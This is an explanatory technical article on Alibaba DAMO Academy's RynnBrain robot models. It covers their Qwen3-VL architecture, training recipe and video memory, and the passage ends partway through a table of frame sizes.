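# How RynnBrain works: its Qwen3-VL base, its memory of video and its grounding in first-person views

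## What is RynnBrain, and what was it built to do?

RynnBrain is a family of AI models for robots, which the DAMO Academy, the research institute of the Chinese company Alibaba, released in February 2026. A RynnBrain model takes images or video together with a written question or request. It replies in words and, when the request calls for it, with positions in the picture, such as a box around a cup, a point on a door handle, or a path for a cloth to follow across a radiator. *RynnBrain* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the DAMO team's technical report, describes the model as a high-level "brain" that perceives a scene and decides what to do in it, while other software moves the limbs. DAMO started with Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose Alibaba model that already understood images and text, and trained it further on 19.89 million samples chosen with robots in mind.

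### Vision-language models, tokens and context windows

Qwen3-VL and RynnBrain are both vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and produce text. For example, a VLM given a photograph of a kitchen can answer a question about what stands next to the sink. It processes both the image and the text as tokens. A token can be a small patch of an image or a piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The model writes its answer by predicting one token after another. RynnBrain points to a location in the same way, by predicting whole numbers from 0 to 1000 that give how far across and how far down the frame the location is.

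The context window is the set of tokens that a model can consider at once. Video fills it quickly because every frame adds tokens. When DAMO trained the navigation version of RynnBrain, the frames, the instruction and the model's output had to fit within 16,384 tokens. If no frame in the window shows a bottle and no text there mentions it, the model has no information to work out where the bottle is.

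That matters more for a robot than for someone asking about photos. A robot mostly works from egocentric video, which is filmed from the viewpoint of the person or robot that is acting. The camera turns away from things and comes back to them from another side, and a hand or an arm often blocks the view. A bottle that was visible half a minute ago may now be behind the robot.

### Why separate the brain from the controller?

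A VLM's answer can't move a robot, which needs a steady stream of commands for its arm and gripper to lift a cup. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can supply those commands by turning images and an instruction into robot movements. Dang and colleagues doubt that the best route is to have one VLA do the whole job, from making sense of "tidy up the sink" to closing the fingers on a plate, though this is possible in principle. They argue that models that learn mainly from recorded robot actions often lose the broad knowledge that a VLM gets from large-scale training on images and text. Ordinary VLMs have that knowledge but struggle to keep track of space and time and to write plans that a robot can carry out. DAMO therefore wanted a model that keeps the VLM's broad knowledge, learns about physical space, and leaves the motor commands to a separate controller.

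One advantage of separating planning from control is that much of the material behind RynnBrain's 19.89 million training samples is ordinary pictures and household video, which can be collected without a robot. To train the controller, DAMO's team had people steer a Franka robot arm through six pick-and-place tasks with three kinds of object. The two models can also differ in size. Dang and colleagues built the controller on the smallest RynnBrain model to keep its response time short, but a planner can be larger because it produces output only once per step. And a point on a door handle is the same whichever robot pulls it, so RynnBrain's training need not tie it to one robot body.

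When one model plans and another acts, information can be lost between them. For example, "pick up the bowl" is ambiguous when two identical bowls are on the table. Dang and colleagues tested this kind of setup, using Google's Gemini to write plans in plain text and π0.5, a general-purpose VLA, to execute them. The pair often grasped or placed the wrong thing when several objects looked alike or the target spot had to be exact. They give no figures for this comparison, but the difficulty is easy to believe, and it partly explains why RynnBrain puts coordinates into its plans.

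### Three faults and four abilities

Dang and colleagues mention the earlier robot brains RoboBrain 2.0, which combines understanding, localisation and planning in a single VLM, and Robix, which puts more weight on natural interaction with people during a task. They find three faults in existing models and set out four abilities that DAMO's RynnBrain should have instead.

DAMO writes that the existing models have a narrow understanding of first-person scenes because their training covers only a few kinds of task or input. It wants RynnBrain to have a broader understanding, which it calls "comprehensive egocentric understanding". The model is meant to judge sizes and distances, count things, read labels and follow what has happened in a video. In the report's showcase examples, it estimates the longest side of a door at 192 centimetres, reads the brand name off a sponge when the user asks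 which one to clean with, and recalls that the steel container is on the table. The user can also ask about a particular object by specifying a frame and a box around the object. Given a box in the second frame of one video, the model answers that the object inside it controls the computer.

Another complaint about earlier models is that they often reason about space from a single image, while a robot that moves through several rooms needs a consistent view over time. RynnBrain was therefore built for "diverse spatiotemporal localization", which means it should find places anywhere in the video it has received. These places can be objects, free areas such as the floor between two sofas, affordance points, or trajectories. An affordance point is where an object can be acted on, such as a handle or a button, so a model asked to turn off the lights should point at the switch. A trajectory is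 a path of up to ten points along which something should move.

The last fault is that earlier models reason and plan in words alone. According to Dang and colleagues, this leads to hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in what the camera recorded, and to plans that are impossible in the physical scene. Two of RynnBrain's abilities address this. In "physically grounded reasoning", the model writes out its reasoning and gives the frame and coordinates of the things it mentions. Asked to lift the patterned pillow on the far left of a sofa, it marks the sofa and the pillow in frame 7 as it reasons, and ends with one point on the pillow, at (347, 369). "Physics-aware planning" does the same in instructions for a controller, so that a step in a plan specifies the object, where to take hold of it and where to put it down. The name overstates the ability, because the plan adds image positions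 to plain words but its format has nothing to represent weight, force or friction.

The list of faults shows clearly enough what DAMO was trying to build, but it deserves some caution as an account of the field. Dang and colleagues are describing competitors' models, they qualify each charge with "typically", "often" or "frequently", and they do not say which earlier model has which fault.

### One errand, from request to movement

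Suppose a robot has filmed a flat while moving through it, and someone asks it to find the water bottle it passed earlier and put it on the shelf. The task and its numbers are invented, but the inputs and outputs follow the formats Dang and colleagues describe.

A RynnBrain base model receives frames from the video, in order, along with the request to locate the bottle. It chooses one frame and replies with its number and the coordinates of a box around the bottle in that frame. For example, it might choose frame 12 and give opposite corners at (410, 520) and (455, 700). The box shows the robot what the bottle looked like and where it appeared in an old frame, but not where the bottle is in the flat, so the robot cannot drive directly to it.

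The navigation version handles getting back to the bottle. It works from written directions and the camera images so far, and at each step it chooses one of four actions: move forward 30 centimetres, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, or stop.

Once the bottle is in view again, the planning version takes over. It receives the request, the current image and a record of the steps so far, and writes the next step. This would be an instruction to pick up the bottle, with a box around it and an affordance point where the gripper should take hold. The step after the grasp would include points marking a free stretch of shelf. These coordinates refer to the latest image, so the controller can use them immediately.

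The controller is a VLA. It takes the image from the start of the step, the instruction with the coordinates written into it as text, fresh pictures from three cameras and the current state of the arm. It outputs a short sequence of arm movements.

Dang and colleagues tested the parts of such an errand in different settings. The navigation model moved through simulated houses, while the planner and the VLA worked together on a real Franka arm. The full errand, from remembering the bottle to putting it on the shelf, fairly illustrates what DAMO intended, but the tests did not combine all of its steps.

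### What DAMO released

DAMO announced RynnBrain on 10 February 2026, and Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Robot ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026) counted seven open-source models. In Alibaba's own announcement, Crystal Liu lists three general models and three specialised ones, which makes six. The two counts agree once one looks at the downloads. Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain 8B*, the official description page for one of the models on the sharing site Hugging Face, shows that the planning version comes in two sizes:

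| Model | DAMO trained it from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | Base model |
| RynnBrain-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Base model |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct | Base model |
| RynnBrain-Plan-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Planning how to handle objects |
| RynnBrain-Plan-30B-A3B | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Planning how to handle objects |
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Navigation |
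| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Chain-of-point reasoning, which puts coordinates into written reasoning |

The numbers in the names give the size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. "30B-A3B" means that the model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them to process each token. The same page lists an eighth model, RynnBrain-4B, without a release date. Neither the announcement nor the technical report mentions a 4B size, so DAMO evidently added it after the launch.

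DAMO seems to have built and tested RynnBrain-VLA without publishing its weights alongside the other models. Dang and colleagues count it among four specialised versions, describe its training and report its results, and they write that all model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) are public. But their launch project page names only the planning, navigation and chain-of-point versions, and the Hugging Face list has no VLA either. Anyone who downloads the family therefore has to find or train a separate controller for the robot arm.

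DAMO released the models it did publish under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute them, including in commercial products. Dang and colleagues also released their code and their own test set, RynnBrain-Bench. Their statement of what is public does not mention the training data, part of which DAMO collected itself, so "open-weight" is a more accurate term for the release than "open-source", which the press used. The dates also vary slightly between sources. The weights were released on 2 February according to the Hugging Face page, eight days before the announcement, and the technical report is dated 17 February.

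### The successor of July 2026

Alibaba DAMO Academy released RynnBrain 1.1 on 16 July 2026, according to its *RynnBrain1.1 9B*. The new version is built on Qwen3.5, a newer Alibaba model, instead of Qwen3-VL, and comes in 2B, 9B and 122B-A10B sizes. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) say in *RynnBrain 1.1* that the first version left two questions underexplored: how to bring the model's outputs closer to what a robot needs to handle objects, and how well RynnBrain serves as the starting point for a VLA.

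Li and colleagues taught all three sizes of RynnBrain 1.1 to predict a contact point, which tells a gripper where to close and at what angle. The 2B and 9B models also learned to draw three-dimensional boxes, with positions and sizes in metres. The first RynnBrain had marked places only on the flat image. To study the starting point for VLAs, the team trained new ones and ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid, a two-armed Astribot-S1 and a Tianji-Wuji system with dexterous hands. VLAs are much more prominent in this version than they were in February, but the list of downloadable 1.1 models again contains only the three base models and no VLA.

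## What does RynnBrain take from Qwen3-VL, and how was it trained further?

RynnBrain takes its entire network from Qwen3-VL, along with the parameter values that Alibaba's Qwen Team had already trained. The network has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, and uses two techniques, DeepStack and Interleaved MRoPE, to control how images enter the language model. Dang and colleagues describe no new network component, so RynnBrain differs from Qwen3-VL in its data, output format and further training. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) is the main source on how the network works.

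### One frame on its way through the network

Suppose the frame with the water bottle from the earlier errand measures 640 by 480 pixels. The vision encoder cuts it into square patches. Each patch is 16 pixels on a side, according to *Qwen3-VL*, Hugging Face's documentation for the model's code, so the frame yields 40 columns and 30 rows, or 1,200 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a patch's vector takes in information from the other patches, so by the end the vector for a patch of clear plastic also carries information about the bottle around it.

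The Qwen Team started from an existing image encoder, SigLIP-2, and trained it further on images of varying sizes. The 8B and 30B-A3B models use a version with about 400 million parameters, while the 2B model uses one with 300 million. RynnBrain-2B therefore has a smaller encoder and a smaller language model than the other RynnBrain models.

Next, the projector, a small two-layer network that the Qwen Team calls a merger, compresses the features of each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token. The 1,200 patches become 300 tokens, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Video needs fewer tokens per frame because, according to Hugging Face, each patch spans two frames. One token then covers the same square in two neighbouring frames, so the pair takes 300 tokens in total. It is unclear whether RynnBrain pairs its frames like this. Dang and colleagues write that the model encodes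 each frame into tokens, and their answer format gives every frame its own number.

Many objects a robot handles are small in the image compared with the 32-pixel square that each token covers. The example box around the bottle ran from 410 to 455 on the horizontal scale of 0 to 1000, which is about 29 pixels in this frame and less than the width of one token. The token's place in the grid is therefore too coarse to locate the edges of the box, so the model has to recover them from detail inside the token vectors.

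The language model processes the visual and text tokens as a single sequence through its own stack of layers. In the 30B-A3B model, a layer contains many sub-networks, the "experts" in a mixture of experts (MoE), and sends each token through only a few of them. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary (151,936 in Hugging Face's default settings). These scores determine the next token of the answer, whether it belongs to a word or a coordinate. Li and colleagues kept this arrangement in RynnBrain 1.1, which has no separate decoder for locations.

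### How DeepStack adds visual detail

Qwen3-VL's language model receives features from three intermediate levels of the encoder as well as from its last layer. The last layer's features are good for recognising what something is, but earlier layers hold more of the fine detail, such as edges and textures. Each intermediate level has its own merger, which produces another 300 tokens for the example frame.

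The model adds these 900 extra tokens to the vectors that the language model has already computed for the same 300 squares, one set at each of the language model's first three layers. It adds them number by number, so the sequence stays at 300 visual tokens and the extra detail takes up no space in the context window.

Meng and colleagues introduced the idea in *DeepStack* (2024), where the extra tokens came from a higher-resolution copy of the image. Their model fitted 2,880 visual tokens into the space of 576 and improved on tests with text-heavy images, such as charts and scanned documents. The Qwen Team instead took the extra tokens from different depths of the encoder.

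In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested how much Qwen3-VL relies on the extra features by giving it two conflicting versions of the same picture. They took 64 photographs, recoloured one object at a time from red to blue, and fed the recoloured version either to the main entry, where the ordinary visual tokens come in, or to the deeper entries that DeepStack adds. They then asked the model what colour the object was and, as a control, asked about a second object that they had not recoloured.

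In the three models that DAMO later trained into RynnBrain, the answers depended mainly on the main entry. Recolouring the object there switched between 41% and 65% of answers to the new colour, after subtracting the change for the control object, while recolouring it at the deeper entries switched between 0% and 2%. The original DeepStack model showed the opposite pattern, with 5% for the main entry and 59% for the deeper ones.

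The deeper entries do have some effect. When Du and colleagues blurred striped test images at every entry, the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL both lost 50 percentage points of accuracy. Restoring sharp features at the deeper entries alone recovered 48 points in the 32B model but only 8 in the 8B model. The 8B model also kept its accuracy on questions about object attributes when the researchers switched off the deeper entries.

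This makes DeepStack a doubtful explanation of any special skill in RynnBrain-8B. Further training could have changed how the model uses the entries, but two Cosmos3 models that were also trained further from Qwen3-VL still followed the main entry. However, Du and colleagues did not test RynnBrain, and naming a colour is a different task from finding the edge of a bottle. They also cite work by Cui and colleagues that links Qwen3-VL's spatial judgements to its early layers, where DeepStack adds its features, and they consider the two findings compatible.

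### How a patch gets its position in time, height and width

A language model uses attention to compare tokens and determine how much each one draws on the others. Without position information, the model would have no direct way to distinguish the top left of a frame from the bottom right. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) adds this information before the comparison. It splits each token's vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position.

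Suppose one pair turns by θ radians per position. For a token at position m looking at a token at position n, that pair contributes

|q| × |k| × cos((m − n)θ + φ)

to the attention score, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows and φ is the angle between them before the rotation. Only the difference m − n appears in the formula. The model can therefore learn a relation such as "three tokens earlier" once and use it anywhere in the sequence.

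Text needs one position number per token, but video has rows, columns and a time order, so Multimodal RoPE (MRoPE) gives every token three numbers, for time, height and width. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) explains that all visual tokens in a frame share one time number, while their height and width numbers follow their row and column in the grid. A text token's three numbers are all the same. *Qwen-3D* (2026) adds that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, each new stretch of text or image continues from the highest number used so far.

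A small example with invented sizes illustrates the rule. It starts with five text tokens at positions 0 to 4, followed by a frame three tokens high and four wide, a time label of four text tokens, and a second frame of the same size. It leaves out the special tokens that mark where an image starts and ends.

| Token | Time | Height | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the five text tokens | 4 | 4 | 4 |
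| Earlier frame, top left | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Earlier frame, row 2, column 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Earlier frame, bottom right | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Start of the time label | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Later frame, row 2, column 3 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

Within a frame, a token and its right-hand neighbour always differ by (0, 0, 1), so "just to the right" is encoded the same way in every frame. But these numbers describe places in the picture rather than in the room, so if the robot turns its head, a bottle that has not moved appears in a different column and gets a different position. The model has to work out from the images that it is the same bottle in the same spot.

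"Interleaved" refers to how the three positions are assigned to pairs of numbers in the vector. These pairs rotate at very different speeds. A pair that turns by 1 radian per step completes almost exactly seven turns in 44 steps, so its angle is nearly the same for two tokens 44 steps apart. A pair that turns by 0.001 radians per step needs more than 6,000 steps for a full turn, which makes it useful over long distances, but its angle barely changes between neighbouring tokens.

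The original MRoPE divided the pairs into three blocks. Twelve pairs, ordered from fastest to slowest, would be assigned as TTTT HHHH WWWW, where T, H and W stand for time, height and width. Time gets only fast pairs, which works badly for long videos. Interleaved MRoPE assigns the pairs in turn, as THW THW THW THW, so that each dimension has fast, medium and slow pairs. The Qwen Team says this significantly improves the handling of long videos. VideoRoPE and HoPE, both listed in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), favour time further by giving it the slow pairs.

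### Time labels and a long context window

Qwen3-VL's position numbers encode the order of the frames, but not how many seconds lie between them. Qwen2.5-VL had based its time numbers on actual time. Long videos therefore produced very large numbers with wide gaps between them, and the model needed training videos at many frame rates to learn what the gaps meant. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team instead put the time in a short text label, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. This adds a few extra tokens.

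In describing how RynnBrain represents video, Dang and colleagues mention only position information that encodes the order of the frames, not these labels. Their output format refers to a frame by its number. The frame number is enough for finding a bottle, since the robot needs to know which picture shows it, but answering how long ago the bottle was there would also require the time.

Qwen3-VL accepts up to 262,144 (256K) tokens. In one test, the Qwen Team placed a frame with the answer to a question in a long video and asked the model to find it. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the team reports 100% accuracy for videos of up to 30 minutes, the length that filled the 256K window. With a technique for stretching the position numbers, accuracy was still 99.5% at about two hours.

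RynnBrain starts with that capacity, but DAMO's later training did not use all of it. The navigation and chain-of-point versions had a limit of 16,384 tokens, one sixteenth of Qwen3-VL's window. Finding one conspicuous frame is easier than keeping track of a flat from a moving camera, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence of how well RynnBrain remembers a room.

### What Qwen3-VL could already locate

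Qwen3-VL could draw boxes and place points before DAMO trained it further. The Qwen Team had taught it to draw boxes using public image collections such as COCO and Objects365, along with data from an automated pipeline. In that pipeline, Qwen2.5-VL proposed objects in unlabelled images, the same model and a detector called Grounding DINO located them, and a quality check removed doubtful results. To teach it to place points, the team combined a public collection called PixMo with converted object-detection data and synthetic examples. The team also trained Qwen3-VL to count objects by marking them.

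RynnBrain's coordinate scale, from 0 to 1000, also comes from Qwen3-VL. The Qwen Team adopted it so that coordinates would not depend on an image's size or shape. The centre is (500, 500) in both a small square picture and a wide video frame. Dang and colleagues write that they "introduce discrete coordinate tokens", in contrast to conventional VLMs, but the scale itself is not new.

Some of the training was already close to robotics. It included labels such as "graspable" and "pressable", and questions about what to move first to reach a book behind a monitor. The team also trained the model to estimate an object's position in three dimensions from one image, and to locate objects, actions and people in video, including first-person recordings. The last stage of training included reinforcement learning on locating things, in which the model produces several answers and training favours the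 ones that score well.

The Qwen Team's own scores, out of 100, for the three models that DAMO started from show where this left room for improvement:

| Starting model | RefCOCO | RefSpatialBench | VSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 85.6 | 30.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 89.1 | 54.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct | 89.7 | 53.1 | 63.2 |

RefCOCO tests whether a model can draw a box around an object that a phrase describes in a single photograph, and even the 2B model did well on it. RefSpatialBench tests whether a model can point to something described by its position relative to other things, and VSI-Bench tests whether it can answer questions about distances, sizes and layout in indoor videos. All three models were much weaker on these two benchmarks, which test the spatial understanding a robot needs.

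DAMO therefore built on Qwen3-VL's existing ability to point. It added more first-person material, a single format that joins a frame number to coordinates, and new kinds of answer such as paths of movement. If RynnBrain scores well on a pointing test, much of that may be due to Qwen3-VL, and only a comparison with the base model can show what DAMO's training added.

### DAMO's training recipe

Dang and colleagues call their main training stage "pretraining", but they started from Qwen3-VL "Instruct" models, which the Qwen Team had already finished training. The Qwen Team had trained Qwen3-VL on about 2.2 trillion tokens in four stages. It trained only the merger at first, then the encoder, merger and language model together on longer and longer sequences. After that, it used about 1.2 million examples to teach the models to follow instructions, trained the smaller ones to imitate stronger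 models, and applied reinforcement learning.

In Alibaba's announcement, Liu describes DAMO's contribution as fine-tuning, which fits better than "pretraining" because RynnBrain starts from the already trained Qwen3-VL. But 19.89 million samples is an unusually large number for fine-tuning, more than sixteen times the number of instruction examples in the Qwen Team's set. The term "embodied pretraining" distinguishes this large stage from the later training of the specialised versions.

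The training objective is the ordinary one for language models. For each sample, the model receives the images, the request and the correct answer up to some token, and it has to predict the next token. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

L = −Σ log P(correct token, given the earlier tokens and the images)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.3.

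Dang and colleagues point out that predicting coordinates as tokens turns finding a position into a classification problem, with each possible number as a class. The loss therefore has no built-in measure of distance. If the correct value is 410 and each number is one token, the loss penalises probability placed on 411 as much as probability placed on 900. The model has to learn from many examples that 410 and 411 are neighbours.

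DAMO trained all parts of the network, including the vision encoder, with these settings:

| Setting | RynnBrain-2B | RynnBrain-8B | RynnBrain-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rate of the vision encoder | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Samples per batch | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The learning rate controls how far the parameters move at each update, and a batch is the group of samples used for one update. One pass through the data takes about 38,800 updates for the 2B model and 19,400 for each of the two larger models. Dang and colleagues trained all three with AdamW, a standard method for computing updates, and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3% of training. They chose the settings after pilot runs on part of the data.

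These learning rates are low. When DAMO later turned RynnBrain-8B into a navigation model, it used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the language model, ten times as high. Low rates make new training less likely to overwrite what a model has already learned. This suits DAMO's aim of keeping Qwen3-VL's general abilities, as does the general image and video data that makes up about a quarter of the mixture. Li and colleagues kept the same learning rates and batch sizes for RynnBrain 1.1.

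### Sharing the work between processors

Liu calls the training system RynnScale and describes it as proprietary. Dang and colleagues don't use that name and write that they have released their training framework as open source, though it is probably the same software. The framework builds on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to run and train models.

To save memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) when training the 2B and 8B models, DAMO split the optimiser's working data across the GPUs and recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them. For the 30B-A3B model, it also divided the experts between two GPUs, which then had to send tokens to each other.

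The framework also saves memory by skipping the output scores for image tokens, which the model never has to predict. Computing all 151,936 scores for every token in a 16,384-token sequence would produce about 2.5 billion numbers, or 5 gigabytes at two bytes each.

A harder problem was that the samples varied widely in length. A request to locate a cup in one photograph makes a short sequence, while a long video with a detailed description makes a much longer one. In data-parallel training, each worker, usually one GPU, processes part of the batch, and all workers must finish before the next update. If every worker gets the same number of samples, one may receive several long videos, and the others have to wait for it to finish.

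DAMO solved this by balancing the number of tokens instead. The software estimates the length of every sample in the batch, sorts the samples from longest to shortest, and assigns each in turn to the worker with the smallest total length so far.

Suppose two workers share six samples of 9,000, 5,000, 4,000, 1,000, 600 and 400 tokens. An unlucky split into three samples each could give one worker 14,600 tokens and the other 5,400. DAMO's method gives the 9,000-token and 1,000-token samples to one worker and the remaining four to the other, so each has 10,000 tokens. The slowest worker then has about a third less to process than in the unlucky split.

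The method is approximate, since attention takes more compute for one long sequence than for several short ones with the same total length. It is fast enough to run while the software loads the next batch, so DAMO can change the data or the settings without sorting everything again in advance.

### Why short answers may count for more

Balancing the tokens left the workers with different numbers of samples, which affected how Dang and colleagues averaged the loss. The traditional method divides the summed loss of all tokens in the batch by the number of tokens. Each worker has only its own token count, so the workers must exchange counts before each update. Dang and colleagues instead averaged the loss within each sample and then across the samples. This requires no exchange because the number of samples per batch is fixed.

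They say they made the change to reduce communication. They report that, together with the load balancing, it doubled training efficiency while training remained stable, but they do not say how much of the gain came from each.

The change also gives short answers more weight in training, although Dang and colleagues do not discuss this. If a batch contains two answers, a 25-token box and a 500-token caption, the per-token method gives the box less than 5% of the weight (25 of 525 tokens). The per-sample method gives both answers equal weight, so each box token counts 20 times as much as each caption token.

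This looks like a useful side effect for a model that should place boxes and points precisely. Many of RynnBrain's answers are short strings of coordinates, and long captions could otherwise dominate its training. But this is an inference from the formula, and it depends on how length is counted. The example counts only the answer's tokens, which is common practice, but Dang and colleagues define length as that of the whole "sequence". If this included the image tokens, most of the advantage would disappear. With 3,000 image tokens in front of both answers, a token of the box would weigh only about 1.16 times as much as a token of the caption.

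The Qwen Team had moved in the opposite direction. It gave up a per-sample loss for Qwen3-VL and adopted a per-token loss with square-root normalisation, to strike a better balance between text and multimodal data. If this means that a token's weight falls with the square root of the answer's length, the two answers compare as follows:

| Method | Weight of the 25-token box in the batch | Weight of a box token relative to a caption token |
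|---|---|---|
| Per token | 4.8% | 1 |
| Square root | 18.3% | 4.5 |
| Per sample | 50% | 20 |

The Qwen Team wanted a general model that also writes long texts well, and a loss that favours short answers could harm that. DAMO needed many short, exact answers and could rely on the writing skills Qwen3-VL already had. Li and colleagues kept the per-sample loss for RynnBrain 1.1.

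## How does RynnBrain remember what its camera has seen?

RynnBrain remembers what its camera has seen by keeping the video in its context window. When someone asks where the water bottle is, the model receives earlier frames with the question and can use any of them to answer. DAMO calls this ability spatiotemporal memory. Dang and colleagues describe no separate database of past events, no map of the flat and no component that follows objects from frame to frame. The model's memory therefore depends on which frames the software puts into the window and how sharp they are.

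### From the camera to the answer

Suppose the robot from the earlier errand has filmed 30 seconds of video at 640 by 480 pixels. The software first takes frames at equal intervals. At two frames a second, the rate DAMO used in its tests, it takes 60 frames, numbered here from 0 to 59. The bottle appears in frame 12, six seconds into the video.

The vision encoder and the projector then turn each frame into 300 visual tokens, with position numbers that record the order of the frames. The whole video becomes 18,000 visual tokens, followed by the request to find the bottle. If RynnBrain merges neighbouring frames in pairs, as Qwen3-VL does by default, the video becomes 9,000 tokens instead.

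In RynnBrain's language model, each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on later ones. Frame 50 can therefore take in information from frame 12, and the words of the answer can take in information from both. Attention gives every available token a score for its relevance and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens the model can draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the model mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their weights.

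For simplicity, suppose one token shows the bottle and the other 17,999 all score zero. The bottle's token gets half of the total weight if it scores 9.8. In a single frame of 300 tokens, it would need a score of only 5.7. The video has sixty times as many tokens, but the score needed is less than twice as high, which helps explain how a model can pick out one item from a long video. A real model repeats this calculation in every layer with many sets of scores. It also has to recognise the bottle, so a blurred bottle may never get a high score.

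Because RynnBrain's parameters do not change while it processes the video and answers, it does not learn the layout of the flat the way it learned to recognise bottles during training. It keeps no lasting record of the flat after answering, so the surrounding software has to supply the video again for the next question or save the results of the earlier computation.

### How this compares with DAMO's claims

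Dang and colleagues write that RynnBrain can find objects and areas and predict trajectories "across its entire episodic memory", and that this gives robots "global spatial awareness". In DAMO's work, episodic memory means the video the model has received. Psychologists use the term for a person's memory of particular past events, so it could wrongly suggest a robot that recalls what happened yesterday.

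In that sense, the first claim is fair, since the model can refer to any frame in its input. The mechanism does not fully support the claim of global awareness, because a box around the bottle in an old frame does not show where the bottle is in the flat.

DAMO also tested this memory on fairly short videos. Its own test set, RynnBrain-Bench, contains 3,616 clips with 577,998 frames, or about 160 frames per clip. At two frames a second, each clip would average about 80 seconds. Dang and colleagues do not give the frame rate used for this count, so the clips could be shorter. On QAEgo4D, an outside test of memory for first-person video, the 8B model did no better than Qwen3-VL.

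RynnBrain's successor, RynnBrain 1.1, works in the same way. Li and colleagues describe it as receiving an ordered sequence of evenly sampled frames, with position information attached to their tokens. They write that this input lets the model represent "object persistence", meaning that an object continues to exist while it is out of view. This is possible because the frames that show the object remain available, but the described design includes no list of hidden objects, so the model has to work out from the frames that the object is still there.

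### Asking about something in an earlier frame

A user can identify an object in a question by giving a frame number and a box instead of a name. This helps when a room contains several similar chairs, or when the user does not know what the object is called.

RynnBrain may need more than one frame to answer a question. In one of DAMO's showcase examples, it is asked for the distance between an object boxed in frame 0 and another boxed in frame 2, and it answers 1.02 metres. The boxes alone cannot give this distance, because the camera may have moved between the two frames. The model has to relate the two views using whatever they have in common.

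In another example, the question is where an object is on a clock face around the robot, with 12 o'clock straight ahead. A box marks the object in frame 5, running from 459 to 696 on the horizontal scale, just to the right of the centre. Based on that frame alone, the object would be at about 12 o'clock, but RynnBrain's answer is 10 o'clock, well to the left.

The difference makes sense because DAMO's prompt for such questions places the robot at the last frame of the video. The camera had turned or moved by then, and the model had to account for that. The two examples show more clearly than a simple question about where something was what DAMO wanted the memory to do. But DAMO selected them, so they don't show how often the ability works.

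The frame number counts the frames the software selected, not all those the camera recorded. At two frames a second, frame 82 comes 41 seconds into the video. If the software instead spreads 512 frames over ten minutes, frame 82 comes about 96 seconds in. A robot's software therefore needs to keep the list of selected frames to match an answer to the right moment in the video.

### Three things that "tracking" can mean

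News reports and product descriptions often say that a robot model can "track objects", which for RynnBrain could mean recalling where an object was, working out how something moved, or predicting a path along which the robot should move something. Its output format depends on the task, and it uses the trajectory format only for a predicted path.

To recall where a water bottle was, RynnBrain gives one video frame and one box marking the bottle in that frame. A conventional tracker instead marks the bottle in every frame where it appears, and keeps the same identity for each object as it moves so that two identical bottles don't get mixed up. RynnBrain's single box is enough to show someone where the bottle was, but it doesn't record what happened to the bottle afterwards.

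When something has moved, RynnBrain can describe the change in words. In one household video, the user asks where they took the steel container from and where they put it. The model answers that it came from the cabinet below and went onto the table. Because the container appears in both places, the model has to use the order of the frames to tell which came first. In another example, it compares two views of a room and says that the camera moved diagonally forward and to the right, but neither answer describes the route in between.

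A trajectory describes a movement that has not happened yet. When asked to move black chopsticks from a container to a metal rack, the chain-of-point version marks the chopsticks in frame 2 and the rack in frame 5. It then gives a trajectory of four points, all in frame 2. Because the rack's coordinates come from a different view, the model has to work out where the trajectory should end in frame 2. The trajectory starts at (258, 404), slightly to the right of the model's box around the chopsticks, whose right edge is at x = 206. A controller that started exactly there might miss the chopsticks.

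The format has one frame number for the whole path, so it is poorly suited to recording past movement, where every point would need its own frame. If the camera turned while a person carried a cup across the room, the cup's positions in different frames would not form a meaningful line in any single picture.

### How much detail fits into the memory?

In its tests, DAMO limited both the number of frames and their total size. It took two frames a second, up to 512 frames, which cover a little over four minutes. For longer videos, it spread the 512 frames evenly over the whole length. All the frames together could contain at most 24,576 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, each covered by one visual token.

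A video with 512 frames leaves

24,576 / 512 = 48 blocks per frame,

which is enough for a picture of 256 by 192 pixels, with eight blocks across and six down. In a shorter video, each frame can be larger. The table applies these limits to videos filmed at 640 by 480 pixels. The last column gives the size of the example bottle, whose box took up 4.5% of the frame's width and 18% of its height.

| Length of video | Frames | Time between frames | Frame size in pixels | Bottle in pixels |
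|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60 | 0.5 seconds | 640 × 480 | 29 × 86 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 0.5 seconds | about 374 × 280 | 17 × 50 |
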